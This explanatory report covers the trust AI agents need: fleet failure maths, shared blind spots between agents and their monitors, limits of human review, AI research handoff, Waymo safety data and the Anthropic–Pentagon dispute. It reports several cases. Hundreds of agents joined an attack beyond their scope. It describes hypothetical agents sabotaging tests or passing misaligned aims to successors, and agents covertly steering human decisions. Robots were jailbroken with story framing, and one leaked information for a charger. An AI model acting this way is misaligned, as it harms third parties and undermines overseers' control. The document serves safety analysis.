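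In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for misbehaviour, explain what "leads" means here. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least "collaborates", which means it does large parts under close direction. Anthropic did not find Claude fully autonomous in any category of research work it measured.

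### What more copies change

Suppose each of the 30,000 agents completes about 33 tasks a day, or a million between them, and one task in a million ends in a serious failure. A single agent would fail about once in 80 years. For the whole fleet, the chance of at least one failure on any given day is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.63

The extra copies have raised exposure without changing each agent's propensity to fail at a given task. For a 99 per cent chance of a full year without a failure, the company would need a failure rate of about one in 36 billion tasks. By the 3/n rule, showing that the agents met this standard would take about 110 billion tasks without a failure, or 300 years of the fleet's work.

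Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues from this kind of accumulation that verifying a model once is not enough to consider it safe. How much the accumulation matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A company that runs thousands of experiments would easily tolerate a 63 per cent daily chance of ruining one, but not the same chance of leaking a model.

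### When copies fail together

The calculation above also assumes that the agents fail independently. But copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, so an input that misleads one copy may mislead them all.

Suppose each of 30,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of making an error on a given day, and each error costs $1,000. The table compares a fleet whose errors are independent with one in which either every agent errs or none does.

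| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per day | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Chance of any error on a given day | 95% | 0.01% |
| How often more than ten agents err on one day | About once in nine years | About once in 27 years |
| Cost of such a day | Usually $11,000 or $12,000 | $30 million |

A company that could survive losing 12,000 dollars but not 30 million should prefer independent errors, although the average loss is the same. If a single error would be a disaster, the company should prefer shared errors, because they would cause a disaster about once in 27 years, while independent errors would cause one almost every day.

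Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns, and the shared cause may lie outside the model. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic searched its records for cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet. It found four, all built by the same outside partner. The average rate of about one in 120 million transcripts is misleading because the risk was much higher in that partner's tests and apparently much lower everywhere else. A random sample of transcripts would almost certainly have missed the problem.

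Shared flaws also make copies worse at checking one another. Suppose one copy reviews the fleet's work and misses 10 per cent of errors. If a second copy misses errors independently, only 1 per cent get past both. But if half of the missed errors, or 5 per cent of the total, are errors that every copy misses, about 5.3 per cent get past two copies and 5 per cent still get past a hundred. For the same expected harm, the agents could err ten times as often with an independent second reviewer, but only 1.9 times as often with one that shares the first reviewer's flaws.

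Pistillo and colleagues cite warnings from Anthropic, METR and the research organisation RAND that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, but they don't estimate how much these blind spots overlap. The onion contract that both Claudius and its manager were ready to accept may have been a small example. Using another company's model as the reviewer might reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar text could still have similar blind spots.

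Copies can also influence one another. In a July 2026 incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages and roughly 700 agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. Blocked tasks had already made single agents more likely to overstep, so peer influence was probably not the only cause. But if it contributed, the number of copies raised the agents' propensity to overstep as well as exposure.

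Tests of one agent at a time can miss this effect. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that arise from interactions between agents. In the simplest of its three settings, one organisation governs every agent and can act on all of them. Anthropic's internal fleet fits that description, at least while its agents stay inside the company's systems.

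### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

The 3/n rule needs so many trials because it uses only whether each one succeeded or failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request. A model's output is partly random, so a harmful request that it nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of working. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability and estimate it by running the same request many times or, with less computation, by reading off the probability the model assigns to a particular answer.

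The riskiest requests tend to follow a regular pattern. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability of the worst request that a tester should expect to find among n requests. Then, for large n, approximately:

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

The researchers fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest requests in a test. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in 100,000,000 chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. The formula predicts that it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, so the worst of 10,000 should have a one in 100 chance and the worst of 100,000 a one in ten chance. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

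In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent of the time across a wider range of test sizes. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

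They also forecast unwanted actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job such as sales or medical help. The model then answered multiple-choice questions under these prompts. One option in each would increase its power, keep it running, or move its weights or other important information elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the bad option more likely than the good one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

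If a forecast of one failure a month is off by a factor of ten, the true rate could be one every three days or one every ten months. The method also assumes that real use is like the test but larger, and the researchers checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what an agent does in open-ended work.

These limits matter especially for research agents, which often work on problems absent from earlier samples. The forecasts also treat each request separately, so they could not have predicted what 1,200 agents would do once they began messaging each other. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with real requests during use. That would help with gradual changes in the work, but less with a sudden change in how the agents interact.

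### Fifty transcripts a week

A company that can't predict its agents' failures can try to catch them as they happen. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most about one in a million.

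Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before people review those 50, so the 50 are not a random sample. Most flags may be false alarms, but if one in 100 is a real problem, there would be 1,000 real problems a week, and people would see at most 50 of them even if the filter were perfect. If each flagged transcript took 15 minutes to read, reading them all would occupy more than 600 people full time. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps.

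Employees also see some of the work their own agents do, but they don't have time to read it all. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many staff now spend time building tools to keep track of agents.

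An agent can keep running for hours after someone notices a problem. In one OpenAI incident, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 900 actions in that time.

A sudden burst of problems would be even harder to handle. Pistillo and colleagues point out that clearing 5,000 flags at 50 a week would take about two years. Staff would presumably work much faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows how much faster. So c, the share of errors that somebody catches and undoes in time, may fall as the number of copies rises, even though a larger fleet requires a higher c.

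Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how many errors get through by planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting those missed by both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has tested the automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but no company has published such a test of its human reviewers. The results might somewhat overstate how many flaws people usually catch, since people look harder when they suspect a test.

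### Execution, review and decisions

AI research combines nearly all the factors that required more trust in the earlier cases. The agents work with little supervision, have access to valuable code and computing power, and run in very large numbers. Small errors have time to compound over long projects, and research problems are new by definition. A mistake may also be hard to undo once a later model has learned from it.

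Pistillo and colleagues call the transfer of this work to agents "handoff" and divide it into execution, review and decision-making. Handoff has gone furthest in execution. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work. These figures measure activity better than progress, because an agent can produce a lot of code that contributes little.

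In the second stage, agents review other agents' work. This includes monitoring them for misbehaviour and judging whether their plans and results are good. Agents also generate some of the tests that developers use on new models, then filter and analyse the results.

Decision-making has shifted least from people to agents. It includes setting the direction of research, such as which questions to study and which experiments to run, and authorising steps with severe or lasting consequences, such as an expensive training run or a model release. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left for a person was setting the direction.

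The pressure to hand more over to the agents is the same one Branwen described for advisers. Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person, so removing the waits could make them five times as fast. A company that keeps people in charge may also fear losing to one that doesn't.

The 26 per cent average doesn't show whether Claude leads any line of research entirely. Claude might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in a quarter of the projects and hardly any elsewhere. In the second case, some lines of research would already run from start to finish with people only supervising. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately any line of research in which AI leads every task.

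### Computing power that agents can spend

Two equally autonomous agents can differ greatly in what they are able to do. Pistillo and colleagues compare an agent that speeds up code on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new kinds of model. The first makes many decisions alone, but they affect only how efficiently existing models run. The second could shape how a successor model learns and how the company tests it.

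They think the most important thing to measure is how much computing power agents can use for experiments at their own discretion. Like money in the shop, computing power lets an agent gain other abilities. An agent with more of it can run more and larger experiments. It can also start more sub-agents, which means it can raise N, the number of instances in the formula for expected harm, on its own. A cap on discretionary computing therefore limits the size of the fleet as well as the computing power used by any one experiment.

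Outsiders can also verify computing use comparatively easily. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic chose to measure how computing is allocated partly for that reason. But a total for the whole company would not show how much computing the agents control. An agent that can use a small amount on any experiment it chooses may need more trust than one that uses a thousand times as much on a training run that people have designed and approved.

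### Flaws that pass to successors

Suppose an agent writes the code that scores a new model's work during training, and the code gives slightly too much credit to reports that claim success. The new model learns to overstate its results. It then helps test the next model, and its overstated reports make that model look better than it is. The original error now affects a second generation of models, even though no agent had a hidden aim.

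Pistillo and colleagues worry more about an agent that does have misaligned aims. It might deliberately give its successor the same aims, or sabotage the tests that would reveal them. They call the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the previous one's misalignment and is more capable of acting on it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has given a similar warning that misalignment that is unusual today could become more common and harder to understand, until people can no longer control it.

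Whether flaws build up depends on how many survive from one generation to the next. Let h be the number of flaws that each existing flaw leaves in the next model after testing, and m the number of new flaws that each generation adds. Then:

flaws in the next model = h × flaws in this model + m

Suppose the first model has ten flaws and m is also ten. If h is 0.5, the number of flaws rises towards 20 and levels off. If h is 1.2, it reaches about 99 after five generations and keeps growing. Good testing lowers h, but agents that help with the testing can raise it.

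Retraining is the main remedy for errors in low-stakes work, where people accept some mistakes because they expect it to correct them. That remedy is weaker in AI research because the mistake may be in the retraining itself. One agent could introduce a flaw that every copy of the successor model would share.

The cycle is still hypothetical, and a flaw in one place may have little effect because developers build new models from many sources of data and test them in many ways. But Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, so such tests may well also miss flaws that nobody knows about.

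### What people still decide

People still control the decisions that matter most for such a cycle. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that staff at AI companies set the overall direction of research and make the major decisions to proceed or stop. An agent could introduce a flaw without permission, but people would have to approve the training run or release that spread it widely.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean that an AI can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company had not reached that point and did not consider it inevitable. In December 2026, its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that recursive self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided because of the uncertainty about alignment.

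Human approval protects a company only if the people giving it use their own judgment. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents changed fewer than 86 per cent of the choices. But a manager who nearly always accepts the agents' proposals is letting them set the direction of research. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but it has not announced which ones.

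Outsiders have trouble checking how much control people retain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot examine that evidence to reach their own.

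### Ten thousand agents working on a proof

A very large fleet of agents can need little trust if software can check its result. In September 2026, OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, by running around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. No team could have reviewed all that text, but software verified the proof.

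If one of those agents made a false step, the proof checker would reject any proof that depended on it, and OpenAI would lose some computing time. Even a blind spot shared by all 10,000 agents would do limited damage, because they would probably find no proof, and everybody would notice that. The agents would still need a secure workspace, since the proof checker wouldn't examine what else they did while looking for a proof.

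Some AI research is easy to check. If an agent makes a program run faster, a timer can confirm the gain and ordinary tests can show whether the output has changed. A company can give thousands of agents that job while trusting each very little. But no comparable test can confirm that a successor model has the aims its developers intended, so the company needs far more trust in the agents that help judge this.

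## Driverless taxis and robots: when software moves physical things

Driverless taxis are the best-measured case of people trusting software with a dangerous machine. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers because American police record crashes and states estimate how far people drive. Nobody keeps comparable records of the mistakes people make when running shops or managing email.

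### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison covers ordinary streets, not freeways, and includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
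| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo takes the human rates from police records and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 per cent. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) set out the method when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

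The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the IIHS figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't work out the crash rates of other companies' driverless cars.

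One objection is that many of the cars are empty, so nobody is inside to be injured. Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did. That largely answers the objection, but empty miles still raise the number of injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile. If Waymo drives two miles to carry a passenger one mile, it has about 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, which is 64 per cent below the human rate instead of 82 per cent. Human taxis drive empty too, so the fairest figure for a taxi ride is probably between the two.

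The comparison also includes drunk and distracted human drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo's newer cars don't seem to explain much of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

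In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so crash data from older miles may not apply to the cars now on the road. He also thinks driverless cars must be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Yet if each driverless mile replaces a riskier human one, total crashes fall as the fleet grows, even though the fleet's own crashes rise. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Reimer's standard is a better guide to what the public will accept than to what would save the most lives.

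### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far would be enough. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a driverless car has exactly that rate, so the chance F of a death in any one mile is 0.0000000109. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n. A tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is lower once that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

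(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The 3/n rule gives the same answer, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's 55 test cars had covered only 1.3 million miles in the six years to 2015, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could show its cars were safe enough by test-driving them before release.

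Ten years later Waymo's fleet has driven almost exactly that distance, mostly as a working taxi service. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. With one death the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles at the human rate and more if the cars are safer.

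These figures assume that nothing is known about the car's safety before it starts driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence a company already has from design and testing. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a car would cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, but see a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 5. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance that they have the more dangerous car drops to about 1 per cent. That takes far less driving than 275 million miles, but the result depends on the engineers' first estimate being sensible. It also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, and Waymo has been changing both.

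### Widening the service by area, weather and speed

Waymo reduces what it has to prove by restricting where and when its cars drive. Engineers call the permitted areas, roads, speeds and weather the operational design domain. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company widens this domain through closed-course trials, then phased testing on public roads.

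Regulators also approve the larger steps. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo's California permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and mainly the city of Los Angeles until November 2025. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then added places such as San Diego and Sacramento, along with a new vehicle. Waymo still had to submit an updated passenger safety plan to a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which it did in *Advice Letter 0004*. The CPUC gave its approval in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), nine months after the DMV.

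Weather has been harder to control. The cities in Waymo's figures get hardly any snow, so its crash record doesn't show how safely its cars drive in snow. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May 2026 because of extreme weather, after some cars had driven into flooded areas.

The hardest step for driverless taxis has been driving at freeway speed. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without them. A car at 65 miles an hour carries nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 25, so a mistake can do much more harm. The cars also handled closed freeway work zones badly. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a June 2026 recall report that listed more than a dozen cases of cars entering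 them. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and brought them back gradually from late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the risk to construction workers (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. A second recall followed in late November, with no final remedy (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

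Waymo said that the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Its favourable statistics cover only crashes on ordinary streets, so they could not have predicted these incidents. Driving on freeways clearly raised exposure and probably raised propensity too, though Waymo has published too little about its freeway driving for outsiders to compare error rates.

The first corrections did not solve the problem, and an earlier fix may also have failed. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road safety regulator is examining whether Waymo's earlier software fix stopped its cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for completing that fix. An announced fix is therefore weak evidence that a problem is solved until the cars have driven with it. Because Waymo had moved in stages, it could at least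 retreat to ordinary streets without closing the whole service.

### A safety standard built around the driver

Carmakers had a method for deciding how reliable a part must be long before driverless taxis existed. The international standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, explain how it rates each hazard on three scales:

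- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E0, incredible, to E4, high probability. In this standard the word means only the chance of being in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, which is much narrower than its meaning in the formula for expected harm.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. It measures whether the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time.

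A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a required level of rigour, from A up to D, or into "quality management" if ordinary quality control is enough. When all three ratings are at least 1, adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means quality management.

Suppose the system that keeps a car in its lane fails at motorway speed. The resulting crash could kill someone, so severity is S3. Cars often drive on motorways, so exposure is E4. The ratings for the two human drivers below are illustrative.

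| Who could correct the car | Controllability | Total | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver | C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
| A driver whose attention has wandered | C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| Nobody | C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

Brewer and colleagues assumed C3 for cars that need no driver, because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals and no rule requires another system that could step in. For random hardware faults, the standard's target at level D is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, ten times stricter than at level B. The fault and the harm it could do are the same in all three rows. The requirement rises because removing the driver removes a safeguard, which lowers c, the share of errors that somebody catches in time.

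An idle driver is a poor safeguard. In simulator studies cited by Brewer and colleagues, people who had spent less than an hour in automated driving took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than when they were driving themselves. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels another 23 to 44 metres in that time.

The standard fits driverless cars imperfectly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) does not cover a system's nominal performance, so it largely excludes cases where a car misreads a row of traffic cones while every component works as designed. Johansson and Sanfridson argue that the number of situations to analyse may be vast, and that a driverless car's own decisions change the analysis. A car that slows down in fog, for example, is less often in danger from a late reaction. They propose instead setting a maximum frequency for each class of harm, which is close to fixing T, the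 tolerable harm, and working backwards. The original method is more manageable for a narrow job. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) applies it to a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks on a motorway's hard shoulder.

### What other AI agents can borrow

Much of this method would suit an agent that pays a company's invoices. The company can list what might go wrong, such as a payment to a fraudster, and ask how much it would cost, how often the agent could make that mistake, and whether anyone could stop the payment in time. If nobody could, the agent or the software around it must be more reliable. The company can also expand the agent's job in stages, from small payments to known suppliers up to large payments to new ones.

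The method works less well when nobody can list the hazards in advance, as the onion contract in Project Vend showed. General agents also lack a good unit for measuring experience. Miles driven in Phoenix are reasonably comparable, but two tasks given to an office agent may have nothing in common.

The biggest gap in ISO 26262 is that it covers malfunctions but not conflicting aims. Unlike a faulty sensor, a system with conflicting aims might wait until it could do the most damage. It might also work to make itself harder to control, whereas the standard treats controllability as a fact about the car and the people near it. Faults and misjudged situations are the more pressing worry for Waymo's software because its job is so narrow. A general-purpose model in charge of a robot would bring both those problems and the risk of conflicting aims.

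### Bodies, split seconds and unsafe stops

Physical errors are often beyond repair. Railway could restore PocketOS's database, but no backup restores a crushed hand.

People also have very little time to intervene. A car at 25 miles an hour covers about 11 metres every second. Waymo's remote staff can help a car get past a blocked street, but they can't reliably save a pedestrian who steps out in front of it. California's new rules, described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and let officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. That is quick enough to keep cars away from a fire but far too slow to prevent a collision, so the software has to avoid collisions almost entirely without human help.

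A software agent that is unsure what to do can usually pause with little harm. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and one that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled in the streets and the company suspended its service. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to the cars being unable to drive without working traffic signals. Waymo said the cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and that too many sent them at once.

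Suppose 1,000 driverless cars ask for help at the same time, each needs 30 seconds, and 50 people are on duty. The last car waits about ten minutes, though on a normal day it would get an answer almost immediately. Asking a person is a sensible precaution for one car, but when the whole fleet asks at once, the waiting cars can block a city.

Even pulling over can be the wrong response. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked and hit her. It then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. A driverless car therefore needs to understand its situation well enough to choose a safe way to stop, which an emergency off-switch can't do for it.

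### Robots controlled by language models

Waymo built its software for driving. Other developers have connected general-purpose language models to robots, usually by letting the model choose the steps while separate software controls the motors.

In October 2025 Andon Labs, the firm behind the vending machine tests, had AI models control a robot vacuum cleaner in a test called Butter-Bench. The robot had to help deliver butter to someone in an office, including finding the right package, noticing if the person had moved, and waiting until they had taken the butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95 per cent. Those models are more than a year old, so current ones may do considerably better.

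The researchers also tested whether a robot with a low battery would reveal confidential information in return for a charger. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a blurry picture of an open laptop's screen, though it may not have recognised what the picture showed. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but disclosed where the laptop was. Both failures involved information that the models could get only because the robot had a camera and could move freely around the office.

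People can also use deceptive requests to make such robots behave dangerously. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used a program to write such requests for a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a simulated self-driving car. The systems accepted requests for harmful actions such as hitting pedestrians or carrying a bomb, often on every attempt. Much as with chatbots, the requests worked by presenting the harmful act as part of a story or game. The models may have been no more likely to accept a deceptive request than they would be in a chat, but a robot can carry out the request itself.

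### Do motors always raise the bar?

An AI that moves things often needs more trust than one that only handles data, but the energy involved and the people nearby matter more than whether there is a motor. A two-tonne taxi at 25 miles an hour has several hundred thousand times as much kinetic energy as a robot vacuum cleaner crossing a room. A vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair needs less trustworthy software than an agent with the password to a hospital's records.

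Except with weapons, physical harm also tends to stay local. A car can hit only what is near it, and witnesses usually notice, whereas a leaked file can reach millions of people within hours and its owner may not know for months. A driver filmed the Waymo passing the police, and the clip had spread widely before the DMV announced its ban. Fleets also grow slowly, because somebody has to build each machine. Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 cars, while Anthropic had about 30,000 research agents running at once and could start more without building anything. Shared software could give a whole fleet the same fault, but each car would still have to encounter a dangerous situation before it hurt anyone.

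Digital agents can also easily affect the physical world. Claudius paid people to restock its fridge, and the shop manager Luna hired staff. PocketOS's agent deleted a database, which disrupted the handover of cars. Connected machines make physical effects even easier to cause. Fortune reported in August 2026 that a prankster had arranged for 50 Waymos to be ordered to the same San Francisco street. An agent with a phone app and a payment card could do the same, moving about a hundred tonnes of machinery without driving any of the cars itself.

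To judge an agent's physical reach, its owner has to consider the people and machines that will act on its messages as well as the agent's own equipment. A contractor who reads an order before digging up a road may catch a mistake. There is no such check if a pump runs any command sent with the right password, so an agent that holds the password needs as much trust as one built into the pump.

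## Autonomous weapons: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, disagreed over whether the military could use Claude in weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The dispute was about one clause in a contract, but it led the government to blacklist Anthropic and reached two federal courts.

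### The contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had its own version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms as looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare".

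The written prohibition limited what the Pentagon was authorised to do with Claude, but no software enforced it, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. If somebody connected Claude to a weapon, the prohibition would not limit what Claude could do.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the one on autonomous weapons. It also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that the law did not yet account for what AI can do with their data.

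### Anthropic's case: the models are not reliable enough

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that Claude should help with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that today's models were "simply not reliable enough" to select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

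Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) cites as the reason the stakes for human life if an error by Claude contributed to the death of American troops or civilians. This is an argument about the trust a job demands. Officers may find a mistake in Claude's plan before anyone acts on it. If Claude makes the same mistake while controlling a weapon, nobody can correct it in time, so c, the share of errors caught and undone, is close to zero, while L, the harm from an error, is the loss of somebody's life.

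### The Pentagon's case: the government decides

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It objected to letting a supplier decide. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as writing that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". An unnamed official told Semafor that the Pentagon was responsible for obeying the law whatever Anthropic's policy was, and that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception".

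The official's point about exceptions has some merit, because nobody can list every emergency when signing a contract. Albergotti's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every contract it had proposed allowed missile defence. An exception for defence didn't satisfy Michael, who wrote in an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) that the military made no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

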